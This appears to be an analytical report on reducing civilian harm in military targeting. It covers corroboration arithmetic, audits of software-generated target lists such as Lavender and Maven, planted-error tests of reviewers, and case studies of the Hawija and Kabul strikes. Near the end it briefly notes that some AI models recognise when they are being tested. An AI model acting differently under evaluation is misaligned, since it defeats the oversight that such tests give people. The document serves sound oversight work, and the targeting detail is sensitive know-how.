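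In February 2025 the acting head of Pentagon policy and the Secretary of the Army separately proposed to eliminate or sharply reduce the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trained and advised the commands. The Army also wanted to abolish the action plan and Instruction 3000.17. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the center, and its next budget proposal cut most of the dedicated posts. As of April 2026 the Secretary of Defense had announced no decision on the February proposals.

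Commands and services acted as if he had. The steering committee stopped meeting, and a combatant command official told the inspector general that the command had largely given up its civilian harm staff and functions by March 2025. Press reports put the overall loss of staff at about 90 percent. If that applies to the 166 positions CIVIC counted, about 17 would remain. The team at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, reportedly fell from ten people to one before the command refilled some posts.

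Red-team training also ended when the Army stopped paying for instructors. The Joint Staff said the courses had not met the threshold for funding. The Joint Staff and the center have since discussed options for training with a red-teaming institute at the University at Albany. Instruction 3000.17 still requires the Army to maintain a school, but an officer who wanted a trained red team for a target list would have trouble finding one.

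The cuts also ended work on a shared database of civilian harm. The inspector general's report describes the database as on track for initial use in October 2025, but user testing had found it unusable, so it might well have been late anyway. Without it, the center lacks the tool the Pentagon had designed for three of its nine legal duties. The Intercept (2026) noted in May that the report came out the same day the commander of the war in Iran said the military had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. In July, The Intercept (2026) described a new report that the Pentagon was developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments of civilian harm. Such software could help a small staff sort allegations, but it would still need reliable records of where and when American forces had struck.

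The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon "may not comply" with its own civilian harm policy and asked for a plan to meet the laws behind it. Elbridge Colby, the Under Secretary for policy, declined to write one. He argued that the department had appointed the senior official the law requires and that the center still had full-time staff. The inspector general answered that the law also assigns specific work to the official and the center. That seems the better reading of the law. Officials from the Joint Staff and the commands had warned that the cuts would increase the danger to American troops and missions as well as to civilians.

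Critics thought the inspector general had been too gentle. The center's former chief of harm assessments told The Intercept that the report was a "whitewash". In an analysis for Just Security, CIVIC treated the report as evidence that the Pentagon was breaking federal law, a stronger conclusion than the inspector general drew. CIVIC also questioned the office's political independence after the dismissal of the previous inspector general. The report is also limited because the evaluation ended in September 2025, before the war with Iran, and because policy officials refused to let the evaluators observe a steering committee meeting or use the tool that tracked progress. Still, its main findings are about money, meetings and staff posts, which are easier to check than the quality of a command's decisions.

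Colby's office expected to finish its review of civilian harm policy by December 31, 2026, so Instruction 3000.17 may change. Directive 3000.09 is also under revision. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Secretary 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) dates the memorandum to June 6, so the update was due by September 4. The Pentagon appears not to have published it by early December. The memorandum calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and the Pentagon could satisfy that without extending the directive to software that only recommends targets.

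## When a second source adds protection: the calculation behind corroboration

American rules leave corroboration to the commander. Israel's stated rule requires analysts to examine targets independently but does not define independence. How independence is defined matters more than the number of sources. Corroboration is meant to catch mistaken nominations that look correct, such as a school misidentified as a depot, or a man whose phone used to belong to a militant. A second source can catch such a mistake only if it isn't wrong for the same reason as the first.

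Two good sources will usually agree, even if they are independent, because both are usually right. The value of the second source depends on how it performs when the first is wrong. If whatever misled the first also misleads the second, their agreement is little evidence that they are right.

### The arithmetic

In this invented example, software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. A second check passes 95 percent of the right nominations and 20 percent of the wrong ones. If its errors are independent of the software's, it passes 855 right nominations and 20 wrong ones. The share of wrong targets falls from 10 percent to 2.3 percent.

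Now suppose that half of the 100 wrong nominations rest on data that both checks use, perhaps an outdated register of buildings, and that the second check passes all 50 of those and 10 of the other 50. The list then has 60 wrong targets and 855 right ones, so 6.6 percent are wrong. Three times as many mistakes have got through, although staff have done the same amount of work and each file shows the same two approvals.

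The general formula needs four quantities. Let *w* be the share of nominations that are wrong at the start, *a* the chance that the second check passes a right nomination, and *b* the chance that it passes a wrong one when the two checks share no bad data. Let *s* be the share of wrong nominations that rest on shared bad data and therefore always pass. Then:

share still wrong = *w*(*s* + (1 − *s*)*b*) / [*w*(*s* + (1 − *s*)*b*) + (1 − *w*)*a*]

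The table applies it to the same 1,000 nominations. The last two rows add a third check that has the same pass rates and is independent of the others except for any shared data.

| Checks after the software's nomination | Right targets left | Wrong targets left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| One, independent | 855 | 20 | 2.3% |
| One, half of the errors shared | 855 | 60 | 6.6% |
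| One, all errors shared | 855 | 100 | 10.5% |
| Two, independent | 812 | 4 | 0.5% |
| Two, half of the errors shared | 812 | 52 | 6.0% |

A second check removes 45 valid targets whether or not its errors are independent. It also removes 80 wrong targets if its errors are independent, 40 if half of them are shared, and none if all of them are shared. In that last case the list is slightly worse than before, and the commander probably trusts it more. A third check that draws on the same bad data removes only eight more wrong targets, along with another 43 valid ones. A rule that requires three sources, regardless of where they come from, can therefore give less protection than two independent sources would.

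If the errors are independent, the second check rejects 125 nominations, 45 of which are valid targets. In deliberate targeting, staff can return the rejected folders for more work and recover some of those targets, but a mobile launcher will probably have gone by then.

The benefit also depends on how accurate the original nominations were. If only 10 of the 1,000 were wrong, the same independent check would remove eight of them and reject about 50 valid targets. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Israel Law Review, 2025), Wolf argues that a precaution is feasible, and so required, when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military burden. Halving a 20% error rate may justify a delay that would be excessive for halving a 1% error rate. Wolf's first precaution is therefore to establish the rate of false positives, meaning civilians or civilian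 objects that the system classes as targets. A force that has never measured this rate would struggle to show that a second source is too burdensome.

### How two checks become one

The simplest way for two checks to lose independence is to share a database. If the software and the analyst both look up a building's function in the same register, a wrong entry will mislead both.

Circular reporting is harder to notice. Suppose an informant tells one agency that a warehouse holds rocket parts. The agency passes the claim to an ally without naming the informant, the ally repeats it in its own assessment, and the first agency takes that assessment as confirmation. Secrecy makes this more likely. A Dutch commission of inquiry, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025), describes how Dutch officers in the coalition against Islamic State received "tearlines", extracts that give the substance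 of a secret report without identifying its source. An officer with two tearlines about the same building may be unable to tell whether both came from the same informant. Agencies could attach an anonymous code to each source, so readers could recognise duplicates without learning who the source was.

Software that fuses data creates a similar problem. An analyst who sees a high score and asks for radio intercepts to confirm it may not know that the score already includes them. The indicators inside the score can also overlap. Wolf cites press reports that Israeli software treated changing phones often, changing address often and sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant as signs of militancy. Weak indicators can be strong in combination, as he explains, but they add less when one circumstance explains several of them. A family fleeing bombardment may change both address and phone repeatedly.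 A model can learn to allow for this if its training data include displaced families, but data from before the war may include few.

An analyst can also lose her independence by seeing the software's result first. If she knows the software has classified a building as a depot, she may read an ordinary delivery lorry as a sign of military supply, even in a fresh image from another sensor.

Finally, some cases are confusing whatever the source. A baker who delivers to several houses used by militants might look like part of their supply network both from the air and in phone records, even though the two sources share no data. The 20 percent in the example therefore has to come from tests on the kind of mistake the software makes, because a check that does well on easy cases may do much worse on confusing ones.

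### Choosing the second source

According to Wolf, a reviewer can catch the software's mistakes either by rechecking the data it used or by applying a feature it did not use. Wolf doubts that anyone could retrace the whole calculation in the time available, so rechecking the data usually means asking whether the result looks right. A reviewer might notice an old date or an unreliable report this way, but is unlikely to notice a false report that looks sound.

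Checking a feature that is new to the software adds more protection if the feature separates right nominations from wrong ones. Wolf illustrates this with press accounts of Lavender in Gaza, which he does not vouch for. Reviewers there reportedly checked only that the person was male. This could catch a woman nominated by mistake, but every wrongly nominated man would pass. A feature that is new to the software can still come from the same bad source, so its origin needs checking too.

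Adding a different type of sensor is the most effective of the usual remedies for shared data, because a false entry in a phone database cannot alter what a camera records. But the sensor has to test the claim that matters. If staff point a drone at a location taken from a phone, the picture may confirm that a man is there without confirming who he is. Wolf notes that software may first classify someone as a militant and then identify and locate him, and that it can go wrong at either step. For example, two excellent sources confirming that a man belongs to an armed group would not reveal that his brother now carries his phone.

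A blind second analyst addresses a different weakness, the influence of the first answer on the second. She receives the underlying material and a neutral question, such as what the building is used for, and records her answer before she learns the software's score or her colleague's conclusion. If she receives only nominated buildings, she will soon guess the expected answer, so staff would have to mix in some that nobody has nominated. This takes more time than countersigning a file, and she will still make the same mistake as the first analyst if both read the same false intercept.

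A different agency may have its own informants, sensors and ways of thinking, or it may add only its approval, as when American agencies vote separately on a target but use the same evidence. The agency should therefore have to list any evidence it holds that was not already in the target folder. If it has none, its agreement is a second reading of the same evidence, which can still catch faulty reasoning.

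If a force can add either evidence with a separate origin or a blind review, but not both, it should usually choose the evidence, because even a careful reviewer cannot correct a falsehood that nothing in the file casts doubt on. Blind review is a sensible addition where judgement plays a large part, as in deciding what an image shows.

Forces could instead require a higher score before the software nominates anyone. In another of Wolf's invented examples, 99 percent of people who show every indicator are real targets, but requiring every indicator would miss half of the real targets. A good independent check might achieve a similar error rate while missing far fewer targets, but only measurements of the particular system could establish that.

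### The strike on Hawija

On the night of 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed warehouses where Islamic State was preparing car bombs in Hawija, an Iraqi town it controlled. The bombs set off a large store of explosives, and the blast wrecked the surrounding industrial zone and part of a nearby residential district. The Dutch commission put civilian deaths at a minimum of 70, while *Committee Sorgdrager*, by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives at least 85. The strike predates the common use of target-nominating software, so it is relevant only by analogy.

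The target was well corroborated by the usual count of sources. According to the commission, American analysts relied on four reports to identify it as a car-bomb factory and weapons store. An organisation that studied improvised bombs added that the warehouses' drive-through access suggested the same use. The CIA agreed, based on four human sources. A senior Dutch officer at US Central Command recalled that the coalition required at least three separate sources for a target, and believed that the Netherlands required only two independent ones.

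But the commission could not establish who or what was behind the four reports, because the Americans had blacked out the sources. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of the CIA's informants also supplied them. The sources were right that the building was a car-bomb factory, but they had not established how much explosive it contained. Papers for the board that validated the target mentioned about six detections of homemade explosives, each during a few minutes of observation, but gave no quantities.

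The estimate of civilian harm could not fill that gap. The American method leaves out secondary explosions because nobody can consistently measure or predict them. It relies on the commander's experience to account for them. An initial plan for five 500-pound bombs appears to have exceeded the coalition's limit of zero expected civilian deaths. Planners replaced four of the bombs with five lighter ones, and the estimate for a night attack fell to zero.

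The CIA had also warned of possible harm to the adjacent residential neighbourhood. The board's papers listed only the warehouses to the east and west under collateral concerns, and two Dutch officers later remembered the area as industrial, not residential. The commission could not determine how planners had used the warning. A second source is of limited use if the people who approve the strike are told that it agrees but not what reservations it raised.

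The Dutch were in a weak position to ask about any of this. Coalition members did not question one another's intelligence. "Intel was intel and we trusted each other," the officer at Central Command told the commission. The Dutch red card holders saw some of the American material only when the strike was up for approval, and had neither a legal adviser nor a military intelligence officer with them at the air operations centre in Qatar. They had the attack moved from 9 p.m. to shortly before midnight, when they expected fewer people on the streets. The commission called this careful, but it would have done little to protect residents of the zone, including displaced families. The commission concluded that both militaries should have known that people lived there.

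Military intelligence officers noticed the problem early. In an addendum, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026) describes the finding in an October 2014 memo that Dutch staff at coalition headquarters could not see the data behind American intelligence. That same month, a Dutch officer in Qatar wrote that, for another strike, he had to take the estimate of civilian harm on trust because he was not allowed to see the calculation.

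In 2025 the commission concluded that the Netherlands had relied entirely on American intelligence and had failed to build its own position, so it could not adequately weigh strikes. In its formal response, *Kabinetsreactie rapport commissie Sorgdrager* (2025), the Dutch cabinet accepted that the staffing had created more risk than necessary. It also argued that some dependence was unavoidable, and noted that the commission had not concluded that better staffing would have changed the outcome.

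A Dutch intelligence officer in Qatar would have been a second reader of the American file, with no Dutch sources in Iraq to check it against. But that officer could have noticed that the file gave no quantity of explosives, and could have asked for one before Dutch aircraft took the mission. Shafaq News' *Netherlands admits “error” in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike* (2026) reported that the Dutch defence minister apologised in January 2026 for "an error based on inaccurate intelligence", although "incomplete" would be closer than "inaccurate" to what the commission found.

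The cabinet has since promised that, on relevant missions, a team with at least legal and intelligence expertise will have to approve each Dutch strike. Previously, the red card holder could only block a strike. Where possible, specialists at home will help the team assess partners' intelligence. If the Netherlands cannot use its own intelligence or see enough of its partners', the cabinet will weigh the risk and tell parliament if it decides to accept that risk. These changes should improve second readings. Independent evidence will depend more on the cabinet's planned spending on drones, satellites and intelligence staff.

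### When there is no second source

Commanders can object that a second source is often unavailable. A launcher may be about to fire, or the target may be in a remote area with one drone overhead and no informants. The war against Islamic State gives the objection some support. The commission cites a study by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that surveillance aircraft were scarce and that requiring hours of video slowed the preparation of targets. Building an intelligence network is also slow. Dutch military intelligence estimated in November 2014 that a stronger position in Iraq would need dozens of extra full-time posts and several million euros, and that getting the right people in place would take nine months to a year. Without extra staff, other missions would have suffered.

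As with review time, the objection is much weaker for a fixed target than for a launcher about to fire. The coalition located the Hawija site in December 2014 and struck it almost six months later. Over most of that period, American intelligence had 13 image scans, only three of which showed activity. The commission could not determine the total hours of observation. A target can spend months on a list while hardly anyone looks at it, so a long wait does not prove that staff had no opportunity to find another source, or that they used the opportunity they had.

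A force with too few analysts or sensors to corroborate every nomination can still choose which ones to check. Suppose it can corroborate only 300 of the 1,000 nominations in the invented example. If it picks them at random, an independent check leaves 76 wrong targets. If it instead picks 300 doubtful nominations that contain 60 of the 100 errors, the same check leaves 52. This works only if staff have some idea which nominations are doubtful, and the software's own confidence may not identify them reliably. Better signs may be the age of the data, reliance on a single informant, or a building's possible civilian use.

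Staff can also compile some independent evidence before an operation begins, such as maps of schools and clinics, records of where displaced people are living and lists from aid organisations. They can then consult it in seconds when a target appears. Such records go out of date and are little help in identifying who is in a passing vehicle, but they may come from sources quite separate from the intelligence behind the nomination.

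If none of this yields a second source, the nomination is as doubtful as it was before the search, and the file should record that. The commander can then keep watching, choose a weapon that would do less harm if the nomination is wrong, or pass the decision to a higher level. He may also decide that the threat justifies striking on one source. In the example, that means accepting a one-in-ten chance that the target is wrong.

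## Testing a target list by sampling, planted errors and red teams

The one-in-ten error rate in the last example was invented. A force can estimate the real rate by drawing nominations at random from the list and checking each one thoroughly. It can also plant false nominations to see how many the reviewers catch, or have a red team argue for removing particular targets.

### How many clean files are enough?

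If a share *p* of a long list is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* nominations contains no mistakes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When 5 percent of the list is wrong, that chance is 0.95^59, or 4.8 percent, for a sample of 59, and just above 5 percent for a sample of 58. An auditor who checks 59 randomly drawn nominations and finds no mistakes can therefore be 95 percent confident that less than 5 percent of the list is wrong. To be equally confident that less than 1 percent is wrong, the auditor needs to find no mistakes in a sample of 299.

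Once a list runs to thousands of targets, its size barely affects how many files the auditor must check. A list of 100 requires somewhat fewer, about 45 for the 5 percent bound. If a proper check takes four hours, 59 files take 236 hours, or about three days for ten auditors, and 299 files take them about 15 days.

A rule that allows no mistakes also fails many fairly good lists. A list with 1 percent of its targets wrong would fail a 59-file audit 45 percent of the time. The auditor could instead check 93 files and allow one mistake, which supports the same 5 percent bound and would pass that list about three times in four. She has to choose the rule before she draws the sample. A commander who could keep ordering new samples until one passed would eventually get almost any list through the audit.

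None of this shows that a particular nomination is correct. A list of 1,000 that passes the 5 percent test could still contain 49 wrong nominations, and the audit would not identify them. The audit's result is also an average across different kinds of target. Software might be nearly always right about radar stations but often wrong about people, so a force that wants a bound for each category needs a full-sized sample from each.

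### What the auditor checks against

The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every mistake in her sample. As with corroboration, this requires evidence from a separate origin, such as a recent image or a person who knows the street.

If she recognises only a share *q* of the mistakes, her chance of finding none becomes (1 − *qp*)^*n*. The table shows how many clean files she needs for 95 percent confidence.

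| Share of the list that is wrong | Auditor recognises every mistake | Auditor recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 29 | 59 |
| Under 5% | 59 | 119 |
| Under 2% | 149 | 299 |
| Under 1% | 299 | 598 |

An auditor who cannot recognise any of the errors in a target list will not find them, however large the sample. Some targets may be impossible to verify before a strike. An auditor can often establish what a building is used for, but whether a man belongs to an armed group may depend on the same intercepts and informants that the software has already used. An honest audit would count such cases as unresolved and report them separately, because counting them as correct would overstate the list's known accuracy.

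What a sample measures also depends on when the auditor draws it. A sample of raw nominations measures the software, while a sample of approved ones measures the software and its reviewers together. Taking both would give a direct estimate of what human approval adds. If 10 percent of raw nominations and 9 percent of approved ones are wrong, the reviewers are adding very little.

### The sample behind Lavender

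According to an investigation by the magazine +972, reposted by iSideWith, Israeli intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred targets from Lavender, software that scores how likely a person is to be a militant. +972 reports that the army then approved adopting Lavender's lists automatically, about two weeks into the war in Gaza. Ynetnews reports that the check found 90 percent accuracy.

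Several hundred people is a reasonable sample. If the staff checked 300 people and found 30 wrongly listed, the true error rate would probably lie between about 7 and 14 percent. But the Israeli military has not published the sample or the standard of proof, so outsiders cannot tell whether the checkers had evidence that Lavender had not already used. If they had none, the true error rate could be higher.

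Even if the result is accurate, it is a poor argument for lighter review. On a list of 10,000 people, an error rate of 10 percent means 1,000 people wrongly marked as militants. The audit seems to have been an adequate measurement, but the army then treated the result as permission to relax review. A force could guard against this by deciding in advance what error rate it will accept and what it will do if the list exceeds that rate, such as halting approvals of that software's nominations until staff find the cause.

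An audit also becomes outdated when the criteria for the target list change. NZ Herald describes Lavender's output as a percentage score, so someone has to decide how high a score puts a person on the list. If commanders later lower that cut-off to get more targets, they add the people whose classification is least certain, and the earlier audit sample includes none of them.

American forces have no comparable trigger. Brian Hudson observes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, submit to an independent audit and account publicly after grave harm to civilians. Such a rule would apply only after people had died, whereas a routine audit with a fixed limit could stop a bad list before the first strike.

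### False nominations as a test of reviewers

Airports have for years tested the officers who screen X-ray images of baggage. Software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that this method, called threat image projection, has two purposes besides measurement. It exposes screeners to threats more often, because people tend to miss things they rarely see, and it gives them regular feedback, which real bags almost never provide. At many airports, under European Union rules, a screener who falls below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before going back to work.

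At the European airport in the study, screeners caught 88 percent of the inserted threats, and earlier studies found rates of about 80 to 90 percent. Fifty-one screeners also rated how realistic 600 of the images were. They judged about a third unrealistic because the object sat at an impossible angle, passed through something else, or was somewhere no terrorist would have hidden it. Unrealistic images were much more common when the software put the threat among loose items in a tray (65 percent) than inside a bag (8 percent).

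Obvious fakes are easier to catch, so the hit rate probably overstates how many real weapons screeners would find. The hit rate is more reliable for comparing screeners, since those who do well on inserted threats also tend to do well on certification tests. The study measured realism and did not test whether the method helps screeners catch more real weapons.

In a comparable test, American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows and they do not. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) cite this practice in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. They propose planting flawed proposals among those that AI agents submit to managers at AI companies, and counting how many the managers overrule. An officer approving nominations is in a similar position, and the count would help to show whether she is exercising judgement or signing whatever arrives. They warn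 that people who suspect a test behave differently, so the results will probably make them look better than they are.

A planted error in a target list is too obvious to be a useful test if, for example, the folder calls a building a barracks but includes a photograph of its playground. Useful planted errors have to resemble the mistakes that software really makes. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for calibrating AI judgement in science, suggests establishing the right answer independently, keeping a verified copy, and then introducing one known error. A targeting staff could take a well-documented folder and change only the date of the newest image, or swap in the phone record of a man's brother. If reviewers catch the old date but miss the brother's record, the staff know which kind of error reviewers need training to catch. The protocol also compares a neutral condition with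 one that explicitly calls for an audit. A force could do the same with its reviewers to see how much their care depends on being told to look for errors.

A catch rate means little without a count of false alarms, because an officer who rejects every nomination catches every planted error but also rejects every valid target. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out four possible outcomes for a screener, who can stop or pass a dangerous bag and stop or pass a harmless one. A catch rate based on a small sample is also imprecise. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent, so a force would do better to pool results across a team before judging anyone.

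If the staff plant enough errors, they can estimate how many real mistakes get through. Suppose reviewers catch 80 percent of the planted errors and also reject 40 nominations that turn out to be real mistakes. If they catch real mistakes at the same rate, the list began with about 50, and about ten are still on it. Real mistakes are probably harder to spot than planted ones, so ten is probably too low.

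### Keeping a planted target from being struck

Planted errors are riskier in target review than in airport screening. When a screener misses a planted gun that exists only on the screen, the passenger walks away with a harmless bag. A planted nomination that a reviewer misses becomes an approved target, and a pilot may receive its coordinates unless something removes it from the list.

The safest test is kept entirely separate from the live list. Reviewers could work through a copy of last month's nominations, with errors added, on a system that cannot send orders. They would know it was an exercise and would probably take more care than usual. A force could reduce that problem by sometimes giving one shift a copied list without telling them, while another shift decides the real nominations. This requires an extra shift of reviewers, which a busy headquarters may not want to spare.

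Planting errors in the live list would be more realistic, but it would need several independent barriers to keep planted entries from being struck. The review screen could display a street in an enemy town while the underlying record held no coordinates that a weapon could use. The system could withdraw each planted entry as soon as a reviewer decided on it, before staff merged the approved targets. Someone outside the targeting staff could keep a sealed register of planted entries and compare it with the final list every day. If 20 entries were planted and only 19 were withdrawn, all strikes from that list would stop until someone found the missing one.

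The barriers could still fail if an officer copies the list into a slide or spreadsheet, because planted entries withdrawn from the list would remain in the copy. For this reason, no planted entry should go into a permanent intelligence database or describe a real school or home in the area of operations. Planted entries should also be kept out of dynamic targeting, since a reviewer with six minutes to decide about a missile launcher should not spend three on a fictional entry.

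No armed force appears to have published results from planting false nominations in a target list, whether software or analysts compiled it. Auditing past decisions is easier because it requires no planted errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which a person agreed with the software, to look for rubber-stamping, and training people on cases known to be wrong. Most organisations examine the disagreements, because those cause arguments, but when a mistaken nomination leads to a strike, the reviewer has agreed with it.

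### A red team for the list

Kelly's bill would use red teams to test whether an enemy could jam or deceive an autonomous weapon. Software could pass such a test and still nominate a school if its database was last updated when the building was a barracks. A red team for the target list examines the nominations themselves and argues for removing them.

A red team would try three main arguments against an entry. The target may be civilian, or have become partly civilian. The entry may be out of date, for example if nothing in the folder shows that anyone has confirmed the building's use in the past two years. Or it may be a duplicate, with the same building listed under two names or the same man under two phone numbers. If a force strikes one entry and leaves its duplicate on the list, it may bomb the site again after rescuers have arrived. Duplicates can also make one report look like two.

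To make its case, the red team must see more than the approving officer usually does. It needs the dated evidence behind the score, with coded sources, and any objections agencies have already raised. It also needs material from outside the folder, such as no-strike lists and public maps. A team that receives only the summary slide can do little more than a devil's advocate at a meeting.

A red team of six people, each working alone and spending an hour on each nomination, can challenge 48 nominations in an eight-hour day. If the software nominates hundreds, the team should mostly choose the doubtful ones. It should add a few at random so that analysts cannot predict which nominations will go unchallenged. The share of errors will be higher among the nominations the team chooses than in the whole list, so its findings cannot replace a random audit.

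If the red team can only advise, a fast-moving headquarters may hit the target before anyone reads the advice. But a veto would give the final say to people who are not accountable for the operation. For deliberate targets, the best compromise seems to be a temporary hold, which takes the nomination off the list until the commander answers the objection in writing. The commander may then restore it. When a launcher is about to fire, even a short hold could amount to a veto, so the team would do better to challenge the criteria for such strikes before the operation starts.

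After a mistaken drone strike in Kabul in 2021, an American review called for a red team, but staff for one may now be hard to find. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reports that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an obvious source of such staff, shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025. No force appears to have published the results of a red team's review of a software-generated target list.

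Outside researchers can study only what happens after a target list is made. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia. This finding is a useful check on official optimism, but casualty records cannot show what share of nominations were wrong, because they leave out the mistakes that reviewers stopped and also reflect the choice of weapon and the rules in force.

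### Software as the challenger

In the closest public case of a systematic challenge to targets, software does part of the checking. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a September 2026 summary of Bloomberg reporting, US Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike on the school in Minab. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also added more open-source information and tightened its reviews of planned targets.

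Software can compare every entry on a target list with a public map overnight. Some targeting experts have proposed this check, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A person can then review the mismatches. A mismatch is only a reason to look again, because public maps contain errors and an enemy could label a depot as a clinic.

The new checks have limits. Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so a mistake it flags may reappear in later target lists unless a person fixes the record. If it uses those same databases to check a target, it may confirm their mistakes, and a reviewer who sees no flag may wrongly assume that the target is sound. The open-source material should help, provided that it does not come from the old records.

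The Pentagon has not published how many targets the upgraded system flags, how many of those flags are right, or how many mistakes it misses. It could find out without endangering civilians. Engineers could plant one error in each of thousands of folders for places whose use they had already verified, run Maven on them offline, and count what it caught. Maven would not behave differently because it suspected an exercise, as a tired officer might, though Pistillo and colleagues note that some AI models do recognise tests.

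## Looking again for civilians just before a strike

An audit can confirm that a warehouse on a target list holds rockets, but not whether anyone will be near it when the bomb arrives, so someone has to look again shortly before the strike. In The Intercept's *Pentagon Report*, Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting until 2025, says staff should establish what the target is and which civilians are at risk, as close to real time as possible.

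An analyst checking whether a place is still military looks for lasting signs of its use, such as a guard post or a playground, and a recent image may be enough. Checking who is there now requires someone to watch it live. Seeing nobody there does not show that the place is military, because a school may be empty during the holidays.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) requires the commands' rules for positive identification to cover the attack itself as well as target development. Its casualty estimates draw on population density tables, which can indicate how many people usually occupy a type of building but not whether a wedding is taking place there at the time of the strike.

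### Who looks, and who can stop the weapon

Before a drone strikes the warehouse, its crew scan the building, the area the blast could reach and the roads leading into it. The crew can be small and far away. A researcher writing in The Conversation sat with three people in Nevada as they operated a British Reaper drone 20,000 feet above Syria. While a crew concentrate on guiding the weapon, a second drone can search for passers-by, as an article in Just Security suggests. If nobody reports civilians, the person with authority over the strike confirms the order and the crew fire.

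Other people watching the same video can help only if their observations reach whoever decides. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* describes a 2011 case in which a drone crew, an analyst in Indiana and Marines at a base 12 miles from a firefight all watched the same figures. The analyst noticed that the figures were shooting away from the Marines in the firefight, a sign that they might not be the enemy. The Marines at the base decided whether to strike, and the missile they approved killed American troops.

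The check can continue after launch. Mike Schmitt and Matthew King explain in Just Security that a pilot, a drone's sensor operator or a soldier on the ground can steer some weapons away from the target in flight. Crews call this a "shift cold". It works mainly with laser-guided weapons, because a GPS-guided bomb flies to coordinates that the crew set before release. Flight times range from under 30 seconds to over a minute. In that time someone has to notice the civilians, decide to divert the weapon, and move the laser far enough for the weapon to follow. A missile turns faster than a bomb, and a 2,000-pound bomb has to land much farther away to spare the same people. The crew also need somewhere safer to send the weapon, which can be hard to find in a city.

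Operators may have only seconds to call off a strike. TheBlaze (2014) reported on an Israeli military video in which a soldier warned, with 20 seconds left of a missile's 30-second flight, that they might have to abort. The missile then appeared to turn away. The video shows that diversion is possible, but not that it is common, because the military chose which video to publish.

American doctrine on close air support describes diversion as "a procedure of last resort" and instructs planners not to present it to decision-makers as a way of reducing civilian harm. This is sensible because a commander who counted on diversion might approve a doubtful strike and leave the crew half a minute to prevent that harm.

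A crew also need to know in advance when they may cancel an attack. According to Schmitt and King, the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* generally does not let subordinates stop an attack just because they disagree with how the commander weighed civilian harm. But subordinates can normally cancel or suspend an attack in light of new information, such as seeing a child walk into the target area.

### How quickly a look goes out of date

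If people enter or leave a building at random, at an average rate of *r* changes an hour, the chance of no change in the *t* hours since the last look is e^(−*rt*). This is the product of the chances of no change in each of the many short slices that make up that time. The chance of at least one change is therefore 1 − e^(−*rt*).

If a change occurs every two hours on average, *r* is 0.5. A look taken ten minutes ago then has an 8 percent chance of being out of date, and one taken three hours ago has a 78 percent chance. The table gives the same calculation for a busier building and a quieter one.

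| Average time between changes | Look is 30 seconds old | 10 minutes old | 1 hour old | 3 hours old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 2.5% | 39% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 2 hours | 0.4% | 8% | 39% | 78% |
| 12 hours | Under 0.1% | 1.4% | 8% | 22% |

A force can also choose the risk it will accept and calculate how recent its last look needs to be. To keep the chance of a change below 5 percent, it needs to look within about six minutes of the strike if changes come every two hours, and within about one minute if they come every 20 minutes.

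The formula also applies to a building's use, which changes much less often than its occupants do. If buildings in an area change use about once in ten years, a year-old photograph has a 10 percent chance of being wrong about what a building is for. If occupants change every two hours, a 12-minute-old look has about the same chance of being wrong about who is inside.

Some changes are departures, which put no one in danger. If a building alternates between empty and occupied, switching every two hours on average, and it was empty three hours ago, the chance that it is occupied now is 48 percent. That is lower than the 78 percent chance that it has changed at least once, but it is close to the 50 percent that someone who had never looked would guess, so the earlier look now provides almost no information.

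The formula assumes that the rate is constant and that each change is independent of the others. Neither is true of most buildings. Few people enter or leave homes between midnight and dawn, so a midnight count goes out of date slowly. At a school, hundreds of children arrive within half an hour. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* recounts how American missiles hit a school in Minab during the morning session. A look before dawn would not have shown how many people were inside at that time. People also move together in war, as when a district flees or rescuers run towards an explosion. A force could estimate separate rates for each hour and type of building, but it would still need live observation to catch unexpected changes.

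Even a fresh look helps only if the people watching recognise what is in front of them.

### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

In the last days of the American evacuation from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in Kabul, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. Human analysts appear to have singled out the car, so the case is only an analogy for targets nominated by software.

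Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and more than 100 Afghans at the airport, and American forces had intelligence warnings of another attack involving a white Corolla. U.S. Central Command (2021) published a briefing in which its commander, General Kenneth McKenzie, gave a timeline. As many as six Reaper drones were watching a compound that the command linked to the Islamic State's Afghan branch when a white Corolla stopped there at 8:52 a.m. Staff followed the car for eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation and was running errands and giving colleagues lifts.

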